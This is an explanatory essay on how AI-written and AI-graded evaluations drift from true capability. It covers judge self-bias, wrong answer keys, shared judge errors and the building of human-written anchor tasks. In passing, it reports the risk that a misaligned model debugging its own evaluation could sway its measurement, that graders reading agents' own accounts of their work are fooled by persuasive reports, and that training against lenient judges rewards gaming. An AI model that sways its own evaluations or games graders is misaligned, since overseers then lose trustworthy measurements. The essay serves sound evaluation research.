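# Anchoring AI-generated evaluations to external ground truth

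## How an evaluation written and graded by AI can lose touch with capability

Developers of AI models find out what a model can do by running evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a way of grading the answers. People used to write most of the tasks, and people or fixed answer keys did the grading. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the test questions, write the rubrics (lists of weighted criteria for a good answer), and serve as AI judges that grade other models' output. They are appealing because they can do this work in large volumes. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a preprint survey of efforts to make web pages more visible in AI search, points out that an AI judge can work through tens of thousands of claims.

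An evaluation is endogenous when its tasks, rubrics or grades come from the AI models under development or from closely related models, such as an earlier version from the same company. Scores on an endogenous evaluation can rise while the capability it is meant to measure stays the same. The developer may have no way of noticing this from the evaluation itself, because the same models produced the questions, the standard for a good answer and the grade.

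### One round of the cycle

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at analysing business data. The current model writes the tasks, each consisting of a spreadsheet, a question about it and a reference answer. The reference answer may be wrong. The tasks also include only the kinds of problem the model comes up with, so they may omit a whole class of problems, such as spreadsheets in which two departments used different currencies and nobody noted it. Later steps cannot repair the omission because they handle only the tasks that exist.

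The model then writes a rubric for each task. Criteria that are easy to check can replace the ones that matter. For example, a rubric may award points for giving a margin of error without requiring the margin to be correct, because that is harder to check. If the reference answer is wrong, a rubric that follows it also awards points for repeating the mistake.

Next, an AI judge applies the rubric to the answers, and it also makes errors. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a preprint on testing models for particular applications, gave a judge the same items repeatedly at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. The judge still changed its verdict on 16.2% of them. Answer length and order also affect judges' verdicts, and judges show self-bias, meaning they favor work produced by themselves or a closely related model.

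How much do such errors matter for the final score? It helps to write the score in a given round as a sum:

P = C + b + e

Here C is the share of such tasks that the model can really do, b is the combined systematic error of the tasks, rubrics and judge, and e is random error. If a judge's inconsistency raises as many grades as it lowers, it belongs to e, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. At a pass rate of 70% on 10,000 tasks, the standard error from sampling is about half a percentage point. But b does not shrink as tasks are added, so ten thousand more tasks written by the same model and graded by the same judge would only give a more precise estimate of C + b.

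The developer now uses the score to choose between candidate versions of the model or as the reward in training. Both uses favour a high b as well as a high C. If the rubric gives credit for mentioning a margin of error, a version that has learned to mention one in every answer will outscore a version that has learned to calculate one. The rubric's flaw then affects how the model behaves as well as how it is scored.

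The winning version writes the next round's tasks and rubrics, and may also do the grading. Its habits then shape what counts as a task or a good answer, so b can grow from round to round, and no step in the loop reduces it.

### Proxy, gold, anchor and drift

The proxy score is an easily computed measure that a developer uses widely and often optimises. In the example, it is the AI judge's grade on AI-written tasks. A gold score is more trusted but takes more effort to obtain, and the developer keeps it out of training and uses it to check the proxy. The gold score may also be imperfect, since even a panel of experts will misgrade some answers.

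An anchor is any evidence from outside the AI generation loop that the developer uses to check proxy scores. It doesn't have to be a score. For example, a customer's complaint about a wrong analysis is a small anchor. An anchor task is a human-written test item that the developer keeps out of training and task generation. A gold score from a stronger AI judge in the same family is not an anchor.

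Drift is a change over time in how the proxy score relates to the capability it should measure. A proxy score that is always five points too high has not drifted, so a developer can still use it to compare one round with the next.

The numbers in this example are invented and reappear in later sections. Over several rounds, the developer records two scores, one on 10,000 AI-written tasks graded by an AI judge and one on 500 human-written anchor tasks.

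| | First round | Last round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI-written tasks (proxy) | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| 500 human-written tasks (anchor) | 68% | 71% | +3 points |
| Gap | 2 points | 14 points | +12 points |

The initial gap of two points is harmless, since the AI-written tasks may simply be a little easier, but its growth by twelve points needs explaining. If the anchor tasks track the capability accurately, b has grown by about twelve points and most of the apparent progress is an artefact. Alternatively, the AI-written tasks may have become easier over the rounds, or the model may have improved a good deal on routine problems that the human writers left out. With only 500 tasks, chance also affects the gap, and the section on anchor tasks shows how much. The developer therefore has good reason to investigate before announcing a fifteen-point improvement.

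### Why agreement within a family is weak evidence

A developer might try to catch these errors without using external ground truth, by having a second copy of the model solve each task to confirm the reference answer and a second judge regrade a sample. If the new answers and grades nearly always match the originals, the evaluation looks sound.

Agreement between two AI graders is weak evidence that their verdicts are correct, because they may make the same errors. Suppose each grader gives the wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of answers and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and 94% of their agreed verdicts (64 out of 68) are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every answer, but only 80% of their agreed verdicts are correct. Models that share training data and methods are likely to be closer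 to the second case.

Switching to another company's model helps, but only partly. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes work by researchers in Tübingen, Hyderabad and Stanford, who measured how much two models' errors overlap beyond what would be expected from their accuracy alone. Across more than 130 models, more capable models made more similar errors. AI judges also gave higher scores to models with error patterns like their own, even after the researchers controlled for real differences in performance.

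Swapping judges has produced mixed results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a preprint that compares 56 benchmarks, replaced a Qwen judge with a Llama judge on four of them and recomputed its statistics over 53 models. All nine of its results held. Another preprint, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), used a Claude model as its main judge. When three judges from other families ranked the Anthropic models, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.600 with the main judge's (1 would mean the same order), though one of the three reached 0.886. Swapping judges can expose a result that depends on one judge's quirks, but a result that survives the swap may still rest on an error that both judges share.

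*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), also a preprint, goes further and argues that when a language model judges a language model's output, the justification is circular, and that neither a better model nor calibration of the judge can fix this. The circularity argument is persuasive for a closed loop, but the claim about calibration goes too far, because human labels add information that the models did not produce. A developer who knows from such labels that a judge passes one bad answer in ten can correct for it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* also treats the judge as an instrument whose error needs to be measured. Most of the checks it recommends (separate model families for writing and grading, blind judging, and random order) improve the judging procedure. Only two add outside information: human grades on a sample, and a measure that needs no judge, such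 as clicks.

### What makes evidence external

Evidence can anchor an evaluation if someone produced it independently of the models, the developer has kept it out of training, and it is relevant to the capability being evaluated.

An evaluation can easily lose its independence little by little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a preprint on self-improving agents, tested judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Every agent and judge belonged to one model family. The preprint acknowledges that, for most of the suite, its agreement figures therefore measure agreement with a model's labels. A reader who saw only the phrase "ground truth" would think the figures were stronger evidence than they are.

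Having people write the test items does not help if the items have reached the training data. Claude Opus 4.6, a model the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 99.79% on the 2025 edition of a high-school mathematics competition. People wrote those problems, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, warns that contamination may have inflated the score. Scores on a set of anchor tasks also lose touch with capability, though more slowly, when a developer never trains on the tasks but keeps choosing the model version that does best on them.

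An evaluation with clean data must also be relevant to the capability a developer wants to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles an index of model capability from benchmark results, though the index is not itself an AI-written test. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the index. A developer who wanted to know whether a model could do such work would have learned little from the index alone.

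External data was only partly relevant in Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, its programming tool. A model read each session and labelled what the user was trying to do, and the researchers compared its labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed. More than 90% of sessions labelled "creating or modifying code" contained code changes. The records came from outside the model and are a good check on that label, but they don't show whether the code was any good.

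### Two cases from Anthropic

Anthropic has described two instances of the problem in its own work, the first in section 1.2.4.4 of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, the company used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals that its developer did not intend, could influence the system that measures it. It said it did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered models trained under its current practices unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It added that it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations.

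That defence addresses sabotage but not ordinary mistakes, which need no motive. A repair to a grading script can stop a crash and also let through answers that should fail. Anthropic gives a related warning that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. The second reason also depends on the quality of the tests behind it, and the section does not name the evaluations that the model helped to repair.

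Some evidence in the card did come from elsewhere. The ARC Prize Foundation scored the model on private puzzles, and outside groups including the UK AI Security Institute tested it. The benchmark tasks had nearly stopped being useful for judging whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, because the model had roughly reached the thresholds below which the company could rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do it with current or near-future tooling. These human judgments were external to the models, but they came from the developer's own staff.

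The second case dates from September 2026, when Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show how much of its AI research is done by AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the measure uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

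According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and arranged them into 542 nodes at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI involvement. Using a separate model guards against one copy approving its own notes, but it does little about a shared tendency to overrate or underrate Claude's contribution.

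BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic also said it planned to embed independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor such metrics. If an evaluator rated even a few hundred of the tasks by hand, those ratings would provide an external anchor for the score. Without such a check, the 26% is a proxy score, and the rise from under 1% is convincing only if the raters applied the same standard at both dates.

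In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a Claude judge decides whether a programming session succeeded. By that measure, success on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The essay also describes a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code, and fixed correctness checks and a timer determine the result. The models made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. The timed test covers a much narrower skill, but a lenient judge can't inflate its results.

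### Four kinds of anchor

The costs and delays below are rough orders of magnitude.

- Human-written anchor tasks cost hours or days of expert time apiece to write and check, after which a developer can run them on each new model and have an answer the same day.
- Human labels on a sample of AI-graded answers cost minutes to hours of a qualified person's time per answer and usually come back within days.
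- Real-world outcomes, such as whether a piece of software still works a month after release, can be cheap to record but often take weeks or months to arrive.
- Expert audits, in which specialists examine tasks, grades and transcripts, take weeks or months of skilled work and depend on the developer for access.

Anchor tasks take more human time to calibrate as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the tests of METR, a nonprofit that rates software tasks by how long they take a human programmer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR estimated the task length it could handle at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Narrowing that interval requires harder tasks, and a person may need 60 hours to complete just one of them so that it can be rated.

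Human labels are cheaper, but researchers often collect very few. In *Enginuity* (2026), a preprint benchmark on engineering diagrams, one expert scored 15 outputs to check the AI judges. The expert's agreement with the judges was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Enginuity* presents this as support for its judges, but 15 outputs are too few to show much either way. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic now advises developers to validate AI graders against human experts.

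One recent audit figure comes from METR's review of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which is a different question from the 26%. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR drew on staff interviews and on internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

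## What goes wrong when models write and grade their own tests

The systematic error b in the earlier formula has several sources, including badly chosen tasks, wrong reference answers and lenient grading. A developer with a small budget for outside evidence needs to know which source distorts scores most. Researchers have begun to measure each one separately, usually by replacing one AI-made part of a test with a human-made or independent part and comparing the scores.

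### Self-bias in writing and in grading

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, a preprint from Google and ETH Zurich, measured self-bias in machine translation. They worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In the basic set-up, one model writes 200 passages in a language such as Bemba or Aymara, all three models translate them into English, and the model that wrote the passages grades the translations. The researchers then took the two roles apart:

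- In the writing-only condition, the model writes the passages, but MetricX-QE, a translation-quality metric unrelated to the three models, does the scoring.
- In the grading-only condition, the passages come from FLORES-200, a collection written by people, and the model only grades.

They turned all scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined a model's self-bias as follows:

self-bias = (average rank the model gets on its own test) − (average rank it gets on the other models' tests)

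A negative value means that the model ranks better on its own test than on the other models' tests. For example, when Claude wrote and graded the test, it gave its own translations an average rank of 1.123. Its average rank was 1.564 on Gemini's test and 1.782 on GPT's, and the mean of those two is 1.673. Claude's self-bias was therefore 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550. The results below are averages over four languages.

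| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All nine values are negative. Every model showed significantly more self-bias when doing both jobs than when only writing, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The grading-only row makes that less clear, because Gemini and GPT had larger values there than when doing both jobs. The passages differed between these conditions, so the rows are not strictly comparable, and they don't establish that the biases add up. Grading does seem to be the bigger problem in translation, since its values are roughly two to three times those for writing.

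When Gemini, GPT and Claude each wrote and graded a translation test, each ranked itself first. A company choosing a translation model would have picked a different one depending on which model's test it used.

Writing the test helps a model even when an unrelated metric does the scoring, partly because models fall into repetitive habits in languages they know poorly. Xu and colleagues found at least ten repeated four-word sequences in 22.3% of Gemini's passages, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara passages repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated it into a clean English sentence about mobile phones. The other models were somewhat more likely to keep the repetition when translating such passages.

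A model also leaves tasks it can't do out of the tests it writes, as in the spreadsheet example. When Gemini had to supply a reference translation with each Bemba passage, the passages became much easier to translate (its MetricX error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73).

Choosing more varied passages reduces the bias that comes from a model writing its own test. When the model wrote the test but didn't grade it, self-bias was closer to zero on the 50 passages least like the model's other passages than on the 50 most like them (−0.170 versus −0.240 for Gemini, and 0.045 versus −0.205 for Claude). When the model also graded the test, the improvement for GPT was not significant.

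There are two reasons not to apply these numbers to other settings. They are based on a comparison with the opinions of two other models, so they measure how much each model favours itself relative to its peers, not how far it departs from the truth. The bias also shrinks in languages that the models know well. When the models wrote passages in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was at most about 0.15 in size. On open-ended chat prompts in English and Korean, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT stayed at about −0.2, nearly the same as its −0.218 in Bemba. A developer who tests in English should therefore expect less self-bias than the table shows. A model that writes tasks at the limit of its ability may behave more like one writing in Bemba, but the experiment did not test this.

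### Wrong answers in the answer key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compare AI-written tests with human-written ones, which brings their definition of self-bias closer to what a developer wants to know. They first calculate a model's relative performance on a test:

R = (the model's score) / (the average score of a set of reference models)

Dividing by the average makes tests of different difficulty comparable. Self-bias is then the difference between two values of R:

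B = R on the model's own test − R on the human-written test

Suppose a model scores 66% on a human-written test where the reference models average 60%, so R is 1.10. On a test it wrote itself, it scores 84% and the reference average is 70%, so R is 1.20 and B is 0.10. The model's raw score rose by 18 points, but much of that rise came from the test being easier for all the models.

The researchers had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with two human-made benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. They then estimated how much of this bias came from each of three sources by changing one part of the test at a time.

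| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model's style of wording | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| The model's choice of questions | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |

Wrong answers in the answer key account for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test and gets a point for it, while a better model that answers correctly loses a point.

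The estimate for wrong answers is the most reliable of the three, because it uses human-written questions and replaces only the human answers with the model's. Isolating the effect of the choice of questions would have required people to reword and answer thousands of AI-written questions. That was impractical, so Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. Some models also appear to have been trained on the human benchmarks, which inflates their scores on those benchmarks and makes their self-bias look smaller than it is.

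For tasks with a definite answer, the answer key is the first thing to check against outside evidence. An expert can solve a sample of the tasks without seeing the key, or a program can check the answers where the task allows it. Open-ended tasks such as translation have no such key, so their grading needs the most attention.

### Valid questions that are too easy

Even a test with a perfect answer key can be a poor measure if its questions are too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and DROP, two human-made reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated sentence implies, and DROP requires counting, comparing or calculating from a passage. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed conference volume, unlike most of the preprints cited here.

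Getting valid questions took a lot of effort. The instructions given to the original human writers worked badly with GPT-4-Turbo, so the researchers wrote new prompts, had the model produce eight questions per passage and filtered them with further calls to the model. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared AI-written and human-written items without knowing which was which. They judged 64.5% of the AI-written CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human originals, and often preferred the AI's versions.

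The researchers then tested five models on both versions. They used only AI-written items that had passed the validity check and on which at least two of three people agreed about the answer. On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the AI-written questions. Some of this gap may exist because the original's writers had to find questions that an older AI system could not answer, while GPT-4-Turbo wrote its questions without this requirement. On CondaQA, all five models were more accurate on the AI-written version, by 0.4 to 14 points.

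The two tests differed in whether they preserved the order of the models. On DROP the order of all five stayed the same. On CondaQA it changed, most of all on a strict measure that gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for all four versions of a passage:

| Model | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (the writer) | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% |
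| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% |

Llama went from first place to last. The three OpenAI models all gained while the models from other companies fell, as self-bias within a model family would produce. The evidence for that explanation is thin, though, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 and 44 groups of passages. Each percentage therefore has a standard error of seven or eight points, and chance could explain part of the change in ranking.

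Gill and colleagues suggest that human writers introduce variety that makes questions harder, while the AI follows its instructions closely and produces simpler items. That would also explain why reviewers liked the AI's questions, since they judged how well each item followed the guidelines, and simple items do so more easily. A developer who asks experts only whether AI-written tasks are valid could therefore approve a test that is much easier than one written by people.

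If model-written tests were always too easy by the same amount, comparisons between versions would suffer little, at least until scores approached 100%. But if each new version writes the next test, that amount can change from round to round, and the change will look like progress or decline. Human-written anchor tasks can reveal this because their difficulty does not depend on the current model.

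### When AI-written tests rank models correctly

AI-written tests do reproduce human rankings in some settings. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes a system that splits a document into sections, lists the topics in each section, and writes one question per topic, with an answer and an explanation. Because the answers are in the document, the model writing the questions needs less knowledge of its own than the models taking the test, which don't see the document.

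The researchers took 12 existing collections of passages with human-written questions and compared how models ranked on those questions and on new AI-written ones. When five models shared the writing, the two rankings correlated at 0.91 for multiple-choice questions. The researchers also rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro from free textbooks, and the rankings there correlated at 0.83 with the original. They checked 120 of the textbook questions by hand and found 111 completely accurate.

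The correlation fell to 0.61 for open-ended questions. Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings do not change between the two formats, but a drop that large matters to anyone who wants to rank models on written answers. The correlation also depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. It was 0.92 for multiple-choice questions by Llama 4 Maverick and 0.25 for those by Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. GPT-4.1-mini's questions included so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%.

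Most of the human-written questions in this comparison came from collections where the reader can see the passage, so Llama 4 Maverick reworded them to make sense without it and added wrong options for the multiple-choice format. These changes could favour AI-written tests in general, and Maverick's in particular, though using other models for the rewording changed the results very little. Majurski and Matuszek also say their approach is not yet suitable for the most capable models.

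Tests of retrieval systems show more clearly when rankings hold. These systems search a collection of documents for relevant passages and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 100 questions for each of four document collections and compared the resulting rankings with those from human questions.

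In one experiment, the language model stayed fixed while the search varied, for example in whether it passed on one, five or ten passages. The rankings mostly agreed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.84 on a measure of word overlap and 0.67 on a measure of similarity in meaning. In another experiment, the search stayed fixed while the language model varied. The rankings of the five models tested often disagreed or even reversed.

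Van Elburg and colleagues think style may explain the difference. Every system in the search experiment used the same language model and wrote in a similar way, so any bias in GPT-4o's questions affected them all about equally. The five language models wrote differently, and one of them was GPT-4o itself. However, the four search settings make only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers τ from 1 to 0.67, and the researchers did no significance tests.

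Taken together, these studies suggest that an AI-written test is most likely to rank systems correctly under the following conditions:

- The systems differ a lot in ability. Xu and colleagues found that their three leading models ranked three weaker open models consistently and with little bias, apart from GPT's treatment of one of them, but remained biased about each other.
- The systems differ in something unrelated to the writer's style, such as search settings.
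- A document or a fixed key determines the right answer, and grading needs little judgment.
- The writer is fluent in the language and capable enough to write sound questions, without being the model whose limits the test is supposed to find.

The developer in the spreadsheet example meets few of these conditions. Successive versions of its model are close in ability, their analyses are open-ended, and the model writes tasks at the limit of what it can do. The developer could improve the comparison by using one fixed writer and one fixed judge for every version, which would make it more like the search experiment. Even then, a correct ranking would show only that the new version is better, not by how much. On DROP, the AI-written questions kept all five models in the correct order but overstated their scores by about 20 points, so a reliable ranking isn't enough to support a claim of a fifteen-point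 improvement.

### Can more models replace outside evidence?

Using several models helps, and it is cheaper than hiring experts. In SILENCER, several models write tests, reword each other's questions and correct the answer key by comparing answers. The method then gives more weight to tests whose results agree with the combined result. This raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Yuan and colleagues could measure the improvement because they had human-made benchmarks, which a developer working in a new area may lack.

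Apartsin and Aperstein's *CoEval* goes further and uses no human labels. It has a pool of models write questions, answer them and grade the answers. It weights each judge by its average agreement with the rest of the panel, and each question by how much the models' scores on it vary, so questions that every model gets right count for little. In a test on science questions with known answers, simple averaging gave a ranking of 13 models that had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking, and weighting raised this to 0.95.

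Weighting also protects a panel from bad judges if their errors are unrelated. On a set of coding and summarisation tasks, the combined scores of four ordinary judges had a correlation of 0.238 with standard automatic scores. After adding a judge that scored at random, one that always gave the same score and one that scored bad answers higher, the correlation was 0.126 with a simple average and 0.228 with weighting. All these correlations are low, partly because the automatic scores measure quality crudely, by similarity to a reference text.

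Apartsin and Aperstein also tested whether judges favour models from their own family. In three small tests with GPT-4o-mini as both judge and candidate, they found differences of 0.04 or less in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1. This is more reassuring than Xu and colleagues' result, but it comes from 40 questions per subject and one fairly weak model.

The method fails when judges share an error. When the researchers added five judges with the same systematic error to four good ones, the five formed the consensus, received all the weight and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein argue that judges from different companies are unlikely to share errors in this way, but one of their own results gives reason to doubt this. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave identical verdicts on every science answer, so they shared any mistakes they made. Their verdicts had a correlation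 of 0.859 with the answer key, although some of the mismatches may be correct answers that the strict key rejected. The earlier finding that more capable models make more similar errors is another reason to doubt the argument.

Another approach relies on what people already believe about which models are stronger. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Meta, describes an AI agent that builds coding tests from changes Meta's engineers made to the company's software. The agent runs several models on each candidate test and accepts it only if it passes two main checks. Models in a higher tier must pass at least 5 percentage points more tasks than models in a lower tier, and every pass rate must lie between 10% and 85%. People set the tiers from release dates and public results. If a candidate fails, the agent changes it and tries again. The paper calls these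 checks "quality anchors", but they contain no evidence about whether any particular answer is right, so they are not anchors in the sense used here.

Changing a test until it confirms an expected ranking risks circularity. On one engineering group's tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% and the supposedly weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent responded by replacing 81 of the 96 tasks with larger code changes, and the gap widened to 67% against 59%. Larger changes may be a better test of ability, but the two models may also have been nearly equal on this group's typical work.

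To check for this risk, Shahidi and colleagues tried the finished tests on comparisons they hadn't used to build them. GPT-5.5 scored 65.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 60.5%, while Opus 4.7 scored 60.6% with high reasoning effort and 54.4% with low. Both differences were in the expected direction and statistically significant, which is good evidence that the tests measure something real about coding ability.

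The researchers also deliberately broke the grading in five ways. One broken grader read only the AI agent's account of its work, not the code. It still ranked the models in the expected order, with pass rates between 90% and 96%. The only check it failed was the 85% ceiling on pass rates, and the researchers note that a stricter pass mark could have let such a grader through. Stronger models evidently also write more convincing accounts of their work, so a correct ranking does not prove that a grader is measuring the right thing.

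The checks miss problems that affect every model alike. Engineers who reviewed 30 of the accepted tasks rated six poor and found five of the 58 grading verdicts wrong. In all five, an answer was failed for leaving out details that the task description had never mentioned. Shahidi and colleagues describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient for a valid test, which seems right. And if a test depends on assuming that a developer's newest model is better than the last, the checks can't show whether it is, which is what the developer most wants to know.

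A third way to do without labels is statistical. Social scientists often use language models to classify texts, and *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, a preprint by Egami and Shin (2026), proposes correcting the errors by combining three or more imperfect classifications.

The idea behind it goes back to the 1970s, and counting the unknowns shows why it can work. Suppose three judges each pass or fail every answer. The seven unknowns are the share of answers that are really correct and, for each judge, the rates at which it passes correct answers and wrong ones. The three verdicts on an answer can form eight patterns, such as pass-pass-fail. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers, enough to solve for the unknowns if each judge does better than chance. With two judges, there would be five unknowns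 and only three independent numbers.

The calculation requires the judges' errors to be independent given the true answer. Otherwise the frequencies can't distinguish correct agreement from a shared mistake. Egami and Shin relax this requirement by letting judges share errors that stem from observed features of a text, such as its length or difficulty. They acknowledge that their method, which uses no human labels, must make assumptions about the AI's errors that methods with human labels don't need. They state their assumption openly, provide ways to test it, and present the two kinds of method as complementary.

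### Why shared errors defeat all three approaches

In an invented example where the assumption fails, two models each write 100 analyses of business data, and three AI judges from different companies grade them. All three judges pass any analysis that explains its method clearly, even if the method is wrong. They make no other errors.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 60 |
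| Wrong but clearly explained | 20 | 24 |
| Wrong and visibly so | 30 | 16 |
| Passed by all three judges | 70 | 84 |

The judges overstate the two models' results by 20 and 24 points, and none of the methods above detects the error. Weighting the three judges by agreement gives them equal weight, because they agree on all 200 answers. If the developer adds a fourth judge that is always correct, it will disagree with the others on 44 answers, and the weighting will treat it as the least reliable of the four.

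The test also passes the checks on expected ranking. The stronger model leads by 14 points, well above the required 5, and both pass rates fall between 10% and 85%. The real gap is only 10 points, so the shared error makes the test look better.

The three judges always agree, so the statistical method has only two patterns of verdicts to work from, three passes or three fails. The simplest explanation is that the judges make no mistakes and 77% of the answers are correct, but only 55% are. Adding the accurate fourth judge doesn't help, because its disagreements with the other three look like random errors of its own. Accounting for features such as clarity would help only if the judges sometimes caught a wrong method in a clear analysis, and here they never do.

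Real judges share only some of their errors, so the damage will usually be smaller than this. But it can grow if the next version of the model explains its wrong answers more clearly without getting more answers right. Its score will then rise, and the judges will still agree. Training against these judges would encourage this change, a problem covered in the section on gold scores.

A person with the right expertise who checked 40 of the 200 answers at random would find the blind spot quickly, because about nine of the 40 would be wrong answers that every judge had passed. The expert doesn't need to be better than the judges overall, as long as they don't share the judges' particular weakness.

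Outside evidence can also come from the task itself. If a program can recalculate the figures in an analysis from the original data, a wrong result will show up even if the model explained its method clearly.

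## Building and protecting a set of human-written anchor tasks

To find out which tasks an AI failed to write, a developer has to compare its set with tasks that people wrote independently, because checking the answers to the AI's tasks won't reveal the missing ones. Building the human-written set means defining the capability, commissioning authors, matching difficulty, verifying answers, splitting the tasks into batches, restricting access and planning when to retire them.

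### Choosing and writing the tasks

The definition has to be specific enough to sample from. For the data-analysis model in the running example, it might be "answering the questions that analysts at customer companies ask about their own spreadsheets". The developer lists the kinds of question this includes and estimates how common each is, using customer requests or interviews with analysts rather than the model's suggestions. The developer then draws kinds of question at random in those proportions and assigns them to authors. If authors chose freely, they might write mostly tasks that are easy to write, and could again leave out spreadsheets with mixed currencies.

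The source material should be unpublished. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a preprint on time-series forecasting models, points out that a test assembled from public archives can't show whether a model has generalised or memorised, no matter how many subjects the test covers.

Task writers should work without AI, or their tasks may share the AI-written set's patterns and omissions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent called GSM1k. A team at the data company Scale AI built it to test whether models had memorised GSM8k, a public collection of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They commissioned the new problems from human writers and used no language model at any point. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve.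 The team requested each step count about as often as it occurs in GSM8k.

To verify the answers, other annotators solved every problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final audit. The team then dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205. At that rate of loss, a developer who wants 500 finished tasks would need to commission about 875.

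Discarding every task with conflicting answers works for school arithmetic, where a mismatch usually means that someone made a careless mistake. On harder tasks, the second solver is more likely to be the one who is wrong, and discarding those tasks makes the set easier. A third expert should settle these disagreements instead.

### Matching the difficulty

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a preprint, defines the quantity that a comparison of this kind measures for a model m:

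inflation gap(m) = score(m, public set) − score(m, matched control set)

In the running example, the AI-written set takes the place of the public one. The difference in scores is informative only if both sets are equally hard for a model with no advantage on either.

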